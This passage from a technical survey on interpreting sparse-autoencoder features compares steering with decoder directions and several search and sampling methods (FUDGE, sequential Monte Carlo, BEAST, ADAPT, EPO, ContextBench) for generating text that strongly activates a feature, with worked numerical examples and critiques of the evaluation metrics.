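There is a simpler way to steer with a dictionary feature, which needs no gradients. One adds the feature's decoder direction d to the hidden state h at every token while the model writes:

h ← h + α · d

Templeton and colleagues made this kind of steering well known by amplifying their Golden Gate Bridge feature. Such steering takes much less compute than PPLM, which needs several forward and backward passes per token. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to control generation, lists such steering vectors among the methods that manipulate a model's internal states, separately from prompting and from methods that only change how the model picks tokens.

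The clean re-run matters even more here. Adding α · d raises the feature's value before the nonlinear function by α times the dot product of d and the feature's encoder weights. If that product is 0.8 and α is 10, a value of −0.5 becomes 7.5 at every token, regardless of the text. A high activation during steering therefore doesn't show that the text itself activates the feature. Unlike the PPLM construction that scores the next token, this procedure never checks whether the words it produces would activate the feature. It relies on the feature making the model write the kind of text that activates it.

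Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, tested this with the 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they generated 896 continuations of 32 tokens with its direction added. They then ran the texts through the model without steering, averaged each feature's activation, and subtracted the averages for unsteered texts.

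One feature fires on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its direction made the model write the digits of years. In the re-run, the ten features whose activations increased most included those for the number two, for a space before a number and for the last digit of a year, but not the month feature itself. A year often follows "1st of January", so the direction probably makes the model continue as if the month had already appeared. Likewise, steering with the direction of a feature that fires on "say" increased the activation of a feature for "hello".

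As hoped, steering with a wedding feature raised that feature's own average activation by 2.35. Only a feature for wedding invitations and venues increased more. Chalnev and colleagues call the month example cherry-picked and don't report what share of features activate on their own steered text. Their examples therefore show that steered text can fail to activate the feature, but not how often.

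### What a feature reads and what it writes

The month example is less strange if one treats a dictionary feature as having two parts. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) defines it as the encoder weights, which determine when the feature activates, together with the decoder direction, which the feature adds to the model's state when it activates. The SAE's training doesn't require a feature to promote the same words that trigger it.

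Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both sides for 100 random features per layer in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They first projected each decoder direction onto the vocabulary to find the 20 tokens it favours most. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations in a corpus that fall on one of these tokens. For the output score, they amplified the feature after the words "In my experience," and looked at the favoured token that then ranked highest. With r as its rank, p as its probability and V as the size of the vocabulary, they computed

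(1 − r/V) · p

and subtracted the same quantity for the unsteered model. A score of 0.81 therefore means that a favoured token received a probability of about 81%.

Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in the layers between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8, which fires on "primary", had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. Strong steering with it produced "school school school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 that favours words like "hair" had an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a readable sentence about a girl's messy hair.

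The hair feature may still activate on text about hair even though its input score was zero, because the score is based only on the tokens where the feature activates. A feature that promotes "hair" might activate on the word before it, such as "her" in "her hair", a phrase that appears in the steered sentence. Arad and colleagues counted favoured tokens in the steered text but did not run that text back through the unaltered model, so their scores don't show whether a feature activates on the text it was used to steer.

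They did show that the output score helps to choose features for steering. Steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 favoured tokens across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 across features with output scores above 0.9. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, they report a two- to threefold improvement over earlier results for SAEs. Part of this improvement came from their replication rather than from filtering. At layer 20, the earlier score was 0.191, their unfiltered score was 0.293, and filtering raised it to 0.546. At layer 31, filtering raised the score only from 0.387 to 0.470. The filtered averages also leave out the concepts whose features scored badly. Prompting the model scored about 1.07 at both layers.

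Two 2026 papers support this distinction using other methods. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) built directions in ten models for concepts from 15 tasks, such as gender and the language of a text. Directions based on activation values were best at recognizing a concept, while those based on gradients were best at changing the model's output. Their gradients come from a prediction loss and produce one fixed direction per concept, so this isn't a test of PPLM. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several steering methods and tasks that the features whose activations correlate most strongly with a behaviour are not the best ones for producing it.

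Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied features whose top examples were disclaimers in which a model states that it is an AI. Steering with these features switched the text to a contemplative voice in Qwen3 1.7B and to a collective "we" in Gemma 2 2B. Someone who saw only the steered text would have explained these features quite differently. The effect of steering can also depend on the preceding text. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compares the effects of the same feature in different contexts that activate it, and cites earlier findings that steering sometimes works against the intended direction. A test with a single neutral opening, like the one in the output score, may therefore miss much of what a feature does.

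### Choosing a direction by its effect on the re-run

Chalnev and colleagues also turned the clean re-run into a way to choose the steering direction. They steered the model with 50,000 different vectors, taken from the decoder of a larger SAE, and measured how each changed the feature activations in the re-run. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts these changes, y, from the steering vector x:

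y = xM + b

Column j of the matrix M, written M_j, is the direction predicted to raise feature j most in the re-run for a given length. Their steering vector is this column, scaled to length one, minus a scaled correction computed from b, which represents changes that occur more or less whatever the vector:

s = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

Unlike the decoder direction, this direction is chosen to produce text that activates the feature. Chalnev and colleagues compared the two on nine topics in Gemma 2 2B, with GPT-4o mini rating how well each text fit the topic and how coherent it was. At the best strength for each topic, the product of the two ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.36 for the new directions and 0.13 for decoder directions. For London, the new direction scored 0.54, while the decoder direction scored 0.006 and produced no mention of the city even at high strength. The advantage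 was smaller in Gemma 2 9B, where the averages were 0.34 and 0.22.

These ratings measure topic and coherence, not activation, so each text still needs its own re-run. Even texts with high activation may suggest too narrow an explanation. At steering strengths well above the best one, the London direction produced text almost entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. A feature for the city could activate on all of these passages, and a researcher who read only them might conclude that the feature was about fashion.

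## Beam search and sampling with next-token probabilities

PPLM changes the model's hidden states, so its output has to be run again through the unmodified model to measure the feature's activation. Another approach leaves the hidden states alone and only influences which of the model's proposed tokens are kept. If the subject model generates the text, the activation at each token depends only on the text up to that token, so the activation measured during generation is the same as in the finished text. A different model can also generate the text, with the subject model used only to score it.

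### Keeping the best of many samples

The simplest method is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n texts, and the researcher runs each through the subject model and keeps the one that activates the feature most. This needs no gradients, and every candidate is an ordinary sample from the prior. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses best-of-n sampling with scores from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's own activations. The model drafts n candidates, each of which corrects, retracts or maintains a statement. The method finds the most common of these actions and, among the candidates that take it, keeps the one with the highest probe score. A feature's activation could replace the probe's score.

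The amount of sampling needed depends on how often the feature fires. A feature active on 0.001% of tokens fires about once per 100,000 sampled tokens, or once in 5,000 passages of 20 tokens each, and that firing may be weak. Features this rare are not unusual. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for the open model Llama 3.1 8B, treats it as satisfactory if about 10% of features don't fire once in 100,000 tokens, although some of those are failures of training.

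A generator trained to target a given feature needs far fewer draws, but it still succeeds less often on the rarest features. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) draws texts from a model trained to write inputs for a given direction. For the rarest quarter of features, the best of eight draws activated the feature 62% of the time, compared with 97% or 98% for each of the other quarters.

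Always keeping the text with the highest activation also favours extreme texts, like text C in the earlier example. A softer version picks one of the n texts at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(β · a(x)). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between the chosen text's distribution and the target distribution q shrinks at a rate of 1/n. For a rare feature, this guarantee only helps once n is very large. If none of the n texts activates the feature, they all have the same weight, and the chosen text is an ordinary sample from the language model.

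### The ideal rule for the next token

Best-of-n sampling wastes effort because it compares texts only after they are complete. To sample from q one token at a time, the generator would have to choose each next token v with probability

q(v | x₁ … xₜ) ∝ p(v | x₁ … xₜ) · E[exp(β · a(x)) | x₁ … xₜ, v]

The second factor is the expected value of exp(β · a(x)) if the language model finishes the text normally after v. It is larger for tokens that are likely to lead to text that activates the feature, even if the tokens themselves don't activate it.

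Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on "Wales" in "New South Wales" and 0 everywhere else. The text so far ends in "New", and β is 0.5. The language model gives "South" a probability of 0.02 and "York" a probability of 0.6. After "South", it gives "Wales" a probability of 0.9. If the feature fires, exp(β · a(x)) is exp(5), or about 148.4, and otherwise it is 1. The expected value of exp(β · a(x)) after "South" is therefore 0.9 · 148.4 + 0.1 · 1, or about 133.7.

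| Next token | Model's probability | Expected exp(β · a) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.02 | 133.7 | 2.67 | 73% |
| York | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 16% |
| All others | 0.38 | 1 | 0.38 | 10% |

The probability of "South" rises from 2% to about 73%, although its own activation is zero. A method that used only the next token's activation would multiply every candidate's probability by exp(0) = 1 and leave "South" at 2%. It would strongly favour "Wales" after "South", but about 98% of its texts would have a different token in place of "South".

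The result is sensitive to β. "South" would get only 12% at β = 0.2 but 99.8% at β = 1. Estimating the expected value is harder than choosing β, and the methods below differ mainly in whether and how they estimate it.

### Predicting the attribute from an unfinished text

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, train a classifier to estimate from the beginning of a text whether the complete text will have some attribute, such as formality. They take complete texts, label each one, and cut it off at different points. Every fragment keeps the label of the complete text. During generation, FUDGE considers the 200 most probable next tokens, multiplies each one's probability by the classifier's estimate for the text including that token, and rescales the products so that they add up to one:

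p(v | x₁ … xₜ, attribute) ∝ p(v | x₁ … xₜ) · P(attribute | x₁ … xₜ, v)

This has the same form as the ideal rule, with a probability in place of the expected exponential. The generator only has to supply its next-token probabilities.

One of FUDGE's passages about space shows the effect of looking ahead. It mentions a "mysterious ship", although "ship" isn't on the list of space words, because the phrase leads easily to "Earth", which is. In a harder test, GPT-2 was given the first line of the couplet that ends a Shakespeare sonnet and had to write the second, which needed to have the right metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time and a fine-tuned model 21%, while PPLM and unaltered GPT-2 never did. PPLM's classifiers take GPT-2's last hidden layer as input, while FUDGE's take the text itself. Yang and Klein suspect that PPLM failed because metre and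 rhyme may be hard to extract from that layer.

For a feature, the attribute could be that its activation will exceed some threshold. A perfect classifier would then estimate a probability of 0.9 after "South" and 0 after every other token, so FUDGE would always choose "South". This is because FUDGE samples only texts with the attribute and has no β to control how strongly the activation affects sampling. Training the predictor to estimate exp(β · a(x)) instead of the attribute's probability would restore the ideal rule.

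Small classifier errors have a large effect when the right token is improbable. If the classifier wrongly estimated 0.01 for every token other than "South", those tokens would have a total weight of 0.98 · 0.01 = 0.0098, against 0.02 · 0.9 = 0.018 for "South". The probability of "South" would fall from 100% to 65%.

Training such a classifier for a rare feature also takes a lot of compute. Yang and Klein trained their couplet classifiers on 10 million GPT-2 texts that contained almost no correct couplets. This worked because they trained separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, each of which is common enough on its own. A researcher usually can't split an unexplained feature into such parts. A feature active on 0.001% of tokens would fire about 2,000 times in 10 million texts of 20 tokens each. Training on corpus passages that activate the feature would take less compute,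 but the classifier would then mostly guide the generator toward meanings already apparent from the corpus.

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on couplets, topics and formality in translation, not on internal features. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) comes closer to that. Its probe takes the current hidden state and the embedding of each of the most probable next tokens, and estimates an internal signal for each token before the model chooses one. The probe is meant to make the model's statements more factual, and it estimates the signal for the candidate token rather than the whole continuation. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) uses a network with only eight hidden neurons to predict, from the hidden state of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, whether the finished response will earn a reward. That reward depends on the written response rather than the hidden state. A similar predictor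 might still suit features, since the state after "New South" presumably already contains the information that "Wales" is likely to follow.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo generates many texts in parallel and shifts computation from unpromising texts to promising ones. At each step, it extends every partial text by one token and gives each a weight. It then samples a new set of the same size from these texts, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Texts with high weights may appear several times in the new set, and those with low weights tend to disappear.

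The weights should reflect how promising a text is, not just how strongly it has activated the feature so far. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, therefore train a twist function ψ, which estimates the value of an unfinished text. The best possible ψ is, up to a constant, the expected value in the ideal rule. If the method draws token v from some distribution r, the weight for that step is

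w = [p(v | x₁ … xₜ) / r(v | x₁ … xₜ)] · ψ(x₁ … xₜ, v) / ψ(x₁ … xₜ)

Suppose 100 partial texts all end in "New", and the next tokens come from the language model, so the first factor is 1. With a perfect ψ, the value of "New" is 0.02 · 133.7 + 0.98 · 1 = 3.65. On average, two texts continue with "South" and get a weight of 133.7/3.65 = 36.6 each, while the other 98 get 1/3.65 = 0.27 each. After the new draw, about 73 texts end in "New South", which matches the ideal rule.

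With only ten partial texts, there is an 82% chance that none continues with "South", and weighting can't add a continuation that was never sampled. Zhao and colleagues instead draw each token with probability proportional to p · ψ, which makes "South" a likely choice from the start. The step weights then vary as little as possible. The last step uses the true score of the complete text, so errors in ψ make the sampling less efficient, but with enough parallel texts it still approaches the right distribution.

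*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a twist function by having the model write several continuations of an unfinished text and averaging their scores. This works well near the end of the phrase. Eight continuations of "New South" will almost certainly include "Wales", but eight continuations of "New" have only about a 14% chance of including it.

It also takes a lot of computation. Trying 200 candidate tokens with eight continuations of 20 tokens each takes 32,000 tokens per choice. Four choices take 128,000 tokens, more than the 100,000 that plain sampling needs on average to make the feature fire once in the earlier example. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues reserve the extra continuations for texts that were duplicated during the redraw and have a low reward. They choose among the other texts by the reward so far, which for a feature would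 usually be zero until it first fires.

They tested on code, mathematics and science questions, while Zhao and colleagues tested on toxic text, product reviews of a given sentiment and filling in missing passages. Neither group used the activation of a dictionary feature as the target. The mathematics applies directly to that target, but these results don't show whether a useful twist function can be trained for a feature that almost never fires.

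The weights can also be used to estimate how often the language model would activate the feature without guidance. In the example, the guided sampler writes "New South Wales" 73.1% of the time after "New", while the language model alone does so 0.02 · 0.9 = 1.8% of the time. Each guided text with the phrase therefore counts as 1.8/73.1, or 0.0246, of an unguided text. If 731 of 1,000 guided texts contain the phrase, the estimate is 731 · 0.0246 = 18 per 1,000, matching the language model's 1.8%.

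Researchers already use such estimates for rare model outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, where plain sampling is infeasible. But reweighting can't account for text that the search never finds. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that the estimate will probably be zero if inputs that cause the output are hard to find. If a feature had two meanings and the sampler found text for only one of them, it would underestimate how often the feature fires.

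### Beam search with the model's own proposals

Beam search makes no attempt to sample from a distribution. It keeps a fixed number of the best partial texts and discards the rest. BEAST, a method that Sadasivan and colleagues introduced in 2024 for attacking chat models, uses the language model to propose tokens and another score to choose among them. With a feature's activation as the score, one step works as follows:

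1. Start with k₁ partial prompts, called the beam.
2. For each prompt, sample k₂ next tokens from the model's most probable ones and append each to a copy of the prompt.
3. Run all k₁ · k₂ candidates through the model and read the feature's activation at the last token.
4. Keep the k₁ candidates with the highest activations and repeat until the prompts are long enough.

Cardoso and colleagues used a beam of 128 prompts with 32 continuations of each, or 4,096 candidates per step, for ten steps. BEAST is fast because it needs no gradients, and a single pass through the model provides both a candidate's activation and the probabilities for its next token. The language-model prior affects which tokens are proposed, but not which candidates are kept.

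BEAST doesn't look ahead either. "New South" and "New York" both have an activation of zero, so BEAST doesn't rank "New South" higher. A large beam may still keep "New South" by chance, especially if few other candidates activate the feature.

Appending tokens only at the end causes a different problem when the score is the activation at the last token. Cardoso and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a feature that fires only on "foo". Once a prompt ends in "foo", adding any other token drops the score to zero. The only way to keep the score high is to add "foo" again, which leads to "foo foo foo". Scoring the maximum activation over the whole prompt would remove the incentive to repeat "foo", but BEAST still couldn't go back and change the words before it, even though different words might make a better prompt.

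Beam search also tends to produce repetitive text when it looks only for probable text, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey. And some features may respond strongly to repetition. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* (Shabalin, Tan and colleagues, 2024) used a search that replaces tokens anywhere in the prompt, yet some of its strongest prompts for a "quite" feature mainly repeated that word.

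The same group also tried a decoding method from AdvPrompter, another system for attacking chat models. It samples likely tokens from a language model and uses an external score to decide which to keep, either one at a time or with a beam. In their post, they report only that the approach "didn't work for maximizing arbitrary features", and they give no figures. Daniel Tan, who co-wrote the post, suggests a possible reason in an informal working note. AdvPrompter uses a model trained to produce the target sequences, so each token in a successful prompt is already fairly probable. With an ordinary language model, some of these tokens may be improbable. For example, "South" has a probability of only 2% after "New", and its activation does not make up for that. Tan wrote the note while the work was under way, so it is evidence that the group met a difficulty, but it does not test his explanation.

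### ADAPT

ADAPT (Cardoso et al., February 2026) starts with beam search and later revises the whole prompt. The search appends likely tokens and also inserts them at random positions in the middle to avoid the "foo foo foo" problem. It runs three groups of prompts separately so that they don't all become variants of the same prompt.

The best prompts then go through 25 rounds of changes. In each round, ADAPT replaces tokens either by sampling from the language model's predictions for that position or by using the gradient estimate from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), with equal probability. GCG starts with a complete prompt and uses the gradient to estimate how each possible replacement would change the activation. It then tries a random selection of the most promising replacements and keeps the best one. ADAPT reserves two places for each group's best prompts and fills the remaining places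 with the best of the other prompts. A penalty for high cross-entropy starts small and increases over the rounds.

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with GCG, BEAST and evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), a method by Thompson and colleagues that extends GCG with a fluency penalty. They used 486 dictionary features from Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of layers 3, 7, 11, 17, 21 and 25. To include different kinds of features, they classified features by three properties from *ContextBench* (2025): how often a feature fires, how concentrated its activation is on single tokens, and how many different tokens trigger it. A run took about 80 seconds on one GPU.

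Two measures compare the generated prompts with corpus examples. The activation ratio is the prompt's activation divided by that of the strongest corpus example, so a prompt with an activation of 60 against a corpus maximum of 50 has a ratio of 1.2. The activation rank is the place the prompt would take among the 15 strongest corpus examples, from 1 (stronger than all of them) to 16 (stronger than none).

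For each of the six pairs of methods, the table lists the share of features on which the better method reached the higher activation.

| Better method | Compared with | Share of features won |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT | EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT | GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG | EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG | BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST | EPO | 50.2% |

ADAPT clearly won every comparison, but a win means a higher activation than the other method, not necessarily than the corpus examples. Its average activation ratio was also at least as good as the others' in all six layers. EPO scored low partly because of the set-up. GCG used its budget on six independent prompts and reported the best, whereas EPO used much of its budget on related prompts with different trade-offs between activation and fluency, which did not count in the comparison.

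GCG outperformed BEAST overall, but BEAST had a slightly higher average ratio in the last layers, where GCG did worse. The two methods also tended to fail on different features. One plausible reason is that GCG's gradient has to pass through more layers to reach a late feature, which may make it less accurate at predicting the effect of replacing a whole token. BEAST doesn't depend on the gradient because it measures each candidate directly.

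Further tests confirmed that the gradient is a noisy guide. For 50 features, Cardoso and colleagues took prompts from earlier GCG runs and generated new replacements, half from the top candidates by gradient and half from the language model's predictions. Among the top gradient candidates, a replacement's rank hardly affected its chance of raising the activation, although the highest-ranked ones accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. The language model's proposals included many improvements with poor gradient ranks. The tokens with the lowest gradient ranks were mostly punctuation and formatting. These results are a good reason to use both sources, as ADAPT does.

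### Starting from text the model wrote

GCG's results also depend on the starting prompt. Cardoso and colleagues ran it from a prompt the model had written and from one made of random tokens, on 50 features from the last three layers, chosen to include many difficult ones. The model-written prompt led to higher activations in 62% of the comparisons. Runs from the same prompt also varied widely, differing by a median of 20% of the corpus maximum.

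The 62% is weaker evidence for the language-model prior than it seems. Cardoso and colleagues compared only one model-written prompt with one random prompt, and they chose the two with the best and worst average results among six starting prompts in the main experiment. Some of the advantage may come from the particular words in those two prompts. A test with many prompts of each kind would show how much is due to the model's writing in general.

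### Human ratings and the value of the prior

Thompson and colleagues argue that a prompt optimized only for activation will be gibberish, much as images optimized this way come out as noise. GCG's prompts do mix languages, scripts and fragments of words. Cardoso and colleagues used human raters to test whether such prompts are useless for understanding a feature.

Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, judged prompts for the 50 difficult features and for ten more whose prompts had beaten the corpus maximum. For each feature, the raters saw an explanation, the strongest corpus examples and, in random order, one prompt each from GCG, GCG with a fluency penalty and ADAPT. They scored each prompt from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the corpus examples). Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement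 and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The fluency penalty made no significant difference to the ratings, but ADAPT's prompts were rated significantly higher than GCG's. For plain GCG, prompts with higher activations tended to get better ratings (correlation 0.645), and most prompts that beat the corpus maximum showed a clear pattern. In a separate test of activation alone, stronger penalties made GCG's results worse, so the penalty didn't help the search escape from poor prompts either.

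These results suggest that the gibberish around a trigger often does little harm. If a feature responds to "magnet", a person can spot the word among jumbled tokens. ADAPT produced such a prompt when it maximized a feature for magnets and one for the Marvel films at the same time. The prompt contains "Stark magnet", a reference to the Marvel character Tony Stark, but is otherwise barely coherent.

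However, the raters already had the explanation and the corpus examples, so they only had to recognize a known pattern, which is easier than finding an unknown one. The ratings partly account for this help, because level 3 was for patterns that raters could understand only with it. But a prompt that revealed a real pattern absent from the corpus examples would have been rated 4 at best, and perhaps 1 if the raters took it for noise. The ratings therefore don't measure what generated text could add to a corpus search.

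The test of the penalty was also narrow, because the raters saw only prompts generated with a cross-entropy weight of 1.0. Most of the features came from the last three layers, where activations tend to be much larger. If a feature's activation can reach 100, lowering the cross-entropy by 5 adds only 5 points to the score, so the search will usually select the prompt with the higher activation. Scaling the weight to each feature might have produced more readable prompts, although the results for stronger penalties suggest that it would also have lowered their activations.

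Besides providing a penalty, the language model can write the starting text and propose tokens, and ADAPT relies heavily on it for both. Cardoso and colleagues compare whole methods, so their results don't show how much of ADAPT's advantage comes from these proposals and how much from the separate groups or the mixture of replacements. The results do show that GCG can find recognizable triggers without a fluency penalty, so finding them doesn't always require a strong prior on the final text.

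Testing an explanation is more demanding. If a search finds a jumble of tokens that contains "magnet" and strongly activates the feature, that is good evidence that the word can trigger the feature, at least in that context, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the feature's sensitivity. Estimating sensitivity requires natural passages that no one selected for their activation, and the language model's fluency matters much more there.

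## Language models as editors inside a prompt search

A search that replaces one token at a time often gets stuck before it reaches a readable sentence. *ContextBench*, a benchmark by Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (ICLR 2026), tests two methods for avoiding this. Both pause the search at regular intervals and have a second language model rewrite the prompts found so far. The resulting texts activated nearly all features more strongly than each feature's top corpus example did. However, the same search without a second model did almost as well, and the result depends on how odd a text can be and still count as fluent.

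### Evolutionary prompt optimization

Both methods extend EPO, the search by Thompson and colleagues that maximizes activation minus λ times cross-entropy. EPO keeps several prompts and assigns each a different λ. In every iteration, it makes many copies of each prompt and replaces one token in each copy, using GCG's gradient estimate to choose the replacements. It then pools the copies and picks the best one for each λ. The final set therefore ranges from readable prompts with low activation to garbled ones with high activation. Because the search often got stuck, Thompson and colleagues also discarded all but one prompt every 30 iterations and continued from the remaining one.

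The results still varied a great deal across 60 runs on the "for example" neuron, each started from different random tokens. The highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. One cause is that many words consist of two tokens. Replacing only one of them makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation, so EPO rejects the change, even if replacing the whole word would improve both fluency and activation. A language model can avoid this by writing the whole word at once.

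### EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting

Every 50 iterations, EPO-Assist sends the current prompts, ranked by activation, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It instructs GPT-4o to correct the grammar of the best prompts, to write at least one text very close to the top prompt, and to try different guesses about what triggers the feature. EPO then continues from these texts. GPT-4o receives neither a description of the feature nor corpus examples, so all its information about the feature comes from the search.

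EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. Unlike ordinary language models, LLaDA learned to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text from the words on both sides. Every 15 iterations, EPO-Inpainting freezes the quarter of the tokens on which the feature is most active. It also freezes each remaining token with a probability of 25%, which helps preserve the sentence's grammar. LLaDA then fills in the rest. In a 36-token prompt, the length Graham and colleagues used, this keeps 9 tokens for their activation and about 7 at random, and replaces about 20.

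A weakness of this rule is that the token on which a feature fires may not be the one that makes it fire. For the earlier feature that fires on "Wales" only in "New South Wales", the rule would freeze "Wales" but might let LLaDA replace "New South", which would remove the activation. Thompson and colleagues measured each token's influence more directly, by trying 32 replacements for it and recording how far the activation fell. Choosing the frozen tokens this way would also protect "New South", but it would require more than 1,000 additional evaluations for a 36-token prompt.

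The second model adds little to the running time. An iteration of EPO took about 1.05 seconds on one GPU, or 158 seconds for a run of 150 iterations. Ten calls to LLaDA add about 5 seconds to such a run, and three calls to GPT-4o add about 20.

### The features and the scoring

Graham and colleagues picked the 205 dictionary features in *ContextBench* by hand from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and from Llama Scope. They rated each feature low, medium or high on firing frequency, vocabulary size and concentration on single tokens, the three properties that Cardoso and colleagues later adopted. For example, a feature for the word "off" has a small vocabulary, while a feature for German text has a large one. Each of the 27 combinations of ratings has at least two features.

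The benchmark excludes features that fire on more than 2% of tokens or on less than 0.001%. This avoids features that are always or never active, but it also removes the rare features that a corpus search is most likely to miss. The benchmark therefore doesn't test generated text on these rare features, where it would be especially useful.

As in the tests of ADAPT, Graham and colleagues scored a text by dividing its activation by the corpus maximum, but they used the highest activation on any token. They counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, to exclude texts that repeat the same word (below 3) and gibberish (above 9). EPO and its two variants started three times per feature from random pieces of web text and kept eight prompts at a time.

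For comparison, GPT-4o wrote new texts of one or two sentences without any search, using Neuronpedia's description of the feature and its top corpus examples.

### Results against corpus examples

| Method | Average score | Features on which it beat the top corpus example |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 96.9% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 94.9% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 95.9% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o without search | 0.45 | 17.3% |

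The appendix of *ContextBench* reports these figures for the 102 Gemma Scope features alone. The 96.9% is 95 of the 98 features for which both EPO-Inpainting and the corpus had a text within the cross-entropy limits.

Nearly all of the advantage over the corpus comes from EPO itself. EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than EPO on 60% of features and a lower one on 37%. For EPO-Assist, the figures were 57% and 38%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both variants gained most on features with a large vocabulary. A feature that responds to a single word probably leaves less room for improvement, since the corpus already contains that word in many contexts.

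The average scores are less reliable than the win rates. Scores are divided by the corpus maximum, so no corpus example should score above 1, but one scores 35.38. The divisor must therefore be wrong for at least one feature. This doesn't affect the win rates, because the two texts being compared are divided by the same number.

The result also depends on the measure. When Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment with the average activation over all tokens as both target and score, EPO-Inpainting beat the top corpus examples on exactly half of the features, and EPO beat them on 67%. They consider the average a less suitable measure, partly because Neuronpedia selects its examples by their maximum. Even so, the 96.9% shows only that the search can produce a higher peak activation, not that it raises activation across the rest of the passage.

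GPT-4o's 17.3% should be read with even more caution. It is 13 of 75 features, because none of GPT-4o's texts for the other 27 fell within the cross-entropy limits. GPT-4o wrote 612 texts, six per feature, and only 261 were within the limits. Most of the others were probably too predictable, since GPT-4o writes fluent prose and the lower limit excludes very fluent prose as well as repetition. With all texts included, GPT-4o's average score rises from 0.45 to 0.68, compared with 0.80 for the corpus examples, and the confidence intervals overlap.

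The comparison also disadvantages any method without access to activations. GPT-4o had six attempts and no feedback, while the top corpus example is the best of a very large collection and EPO measures the activation on every candidate. A text that reaches two thirds of the corpus maximum loses this comparison, but it would still be good evidence that the feature responds to what the text describes. The 17.3% therefore shows that prompting rarely finds a feature's strongest trigger, but prompted sentences may still be suitable for testing an explanation.

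### Descriptions that the search corrected

Graham and colleagues describe two features for which the search revealed something that the existing material did not. The top corpus examples of one feature suggested that it fires mainly on recent celebrities. EPO and its variants reached higher activations with famous people from the past, so that explanation was too narrow. Web text contains more about current celebrities, which may be why they filled the top corpus examples.

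The other feature had a misleading description on Neuronpedia. GPT-4o followed that description and wrote texts that activated the feature only weakly. A description is probably wrong if text written to fit it barely activates the feature, but the weak activation doesn't reveal the right description. The search, which used no description, found that the feature fires mostly on the number "1".

These are selected examples, and *ContextBench* doesn't report how often the search corrects a description. Measuring this would require writing new explanations from the search results and testing them on passages not used in the search.

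### Cross-entropy as a measure of fluency

The claim that these texts are fluent depends on the upper limit of 9 for cross-entropy. At 9, the language model gives a typical token a probability of about 1 in 8,100, compared with 1 in 400 at 6 and 1 in 20 at 3. Thompson and colleagues treated 6 as the limit of the normal range for 12-token prompts. One prompt they found for the "for example" neuron reads "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example". Its cross-entropy was 7.68 under Pythia-12B, so it would count as fluent in *ContextBench*.

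A stricter cross-entropy limit could change the comparison with the corpus. Thompson and colleagues searched 100 million tokens of the Pile for text that matched random directions in Pythia-12B's activation space, and ran EPO on the same directions. EPO reached higher values with no limit on cross-entropy, but the corpus examples were slightly better when only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 counted. This result may not hold for dictionary features, and on the "for example" neuron EPO still exceeded the corpus by 1 to 1.5 at a cross-entropy of 4. But Graham and colleagues report no win rates for a limit near 6, so it is unclear how many of EPO-Inpainting's 95 wins would remain.

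They did check cross-entropy against human judgment. Five people rated the fluency of 80 sentences from another task in the benchmark, where each method rewrites one sentence of a short story to change the word the model predicts at the end. The average ratings closely matched the ranking by cross-entropy (correlation 0.94). This is good evidence that cross-entropy can separate clearly fluent text from clearly broken text. But the methods differ greatly in fluency, which makes a high correlation easier to get, and the result doesn't show that people find text near the limit of 9 acceptable.

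Cross-entropy also has problems that no choice of limit would solve. Graham and colleagues point out that it favours generic sentences and repetition, and that it depends on the model that computes it. Because it is an average, it can also stay low even when the text contains one strange token, which may be what activates the feature. If 35 tokens each have a surprise of 3 and one has a surprise of 15, the average is only 3.3.

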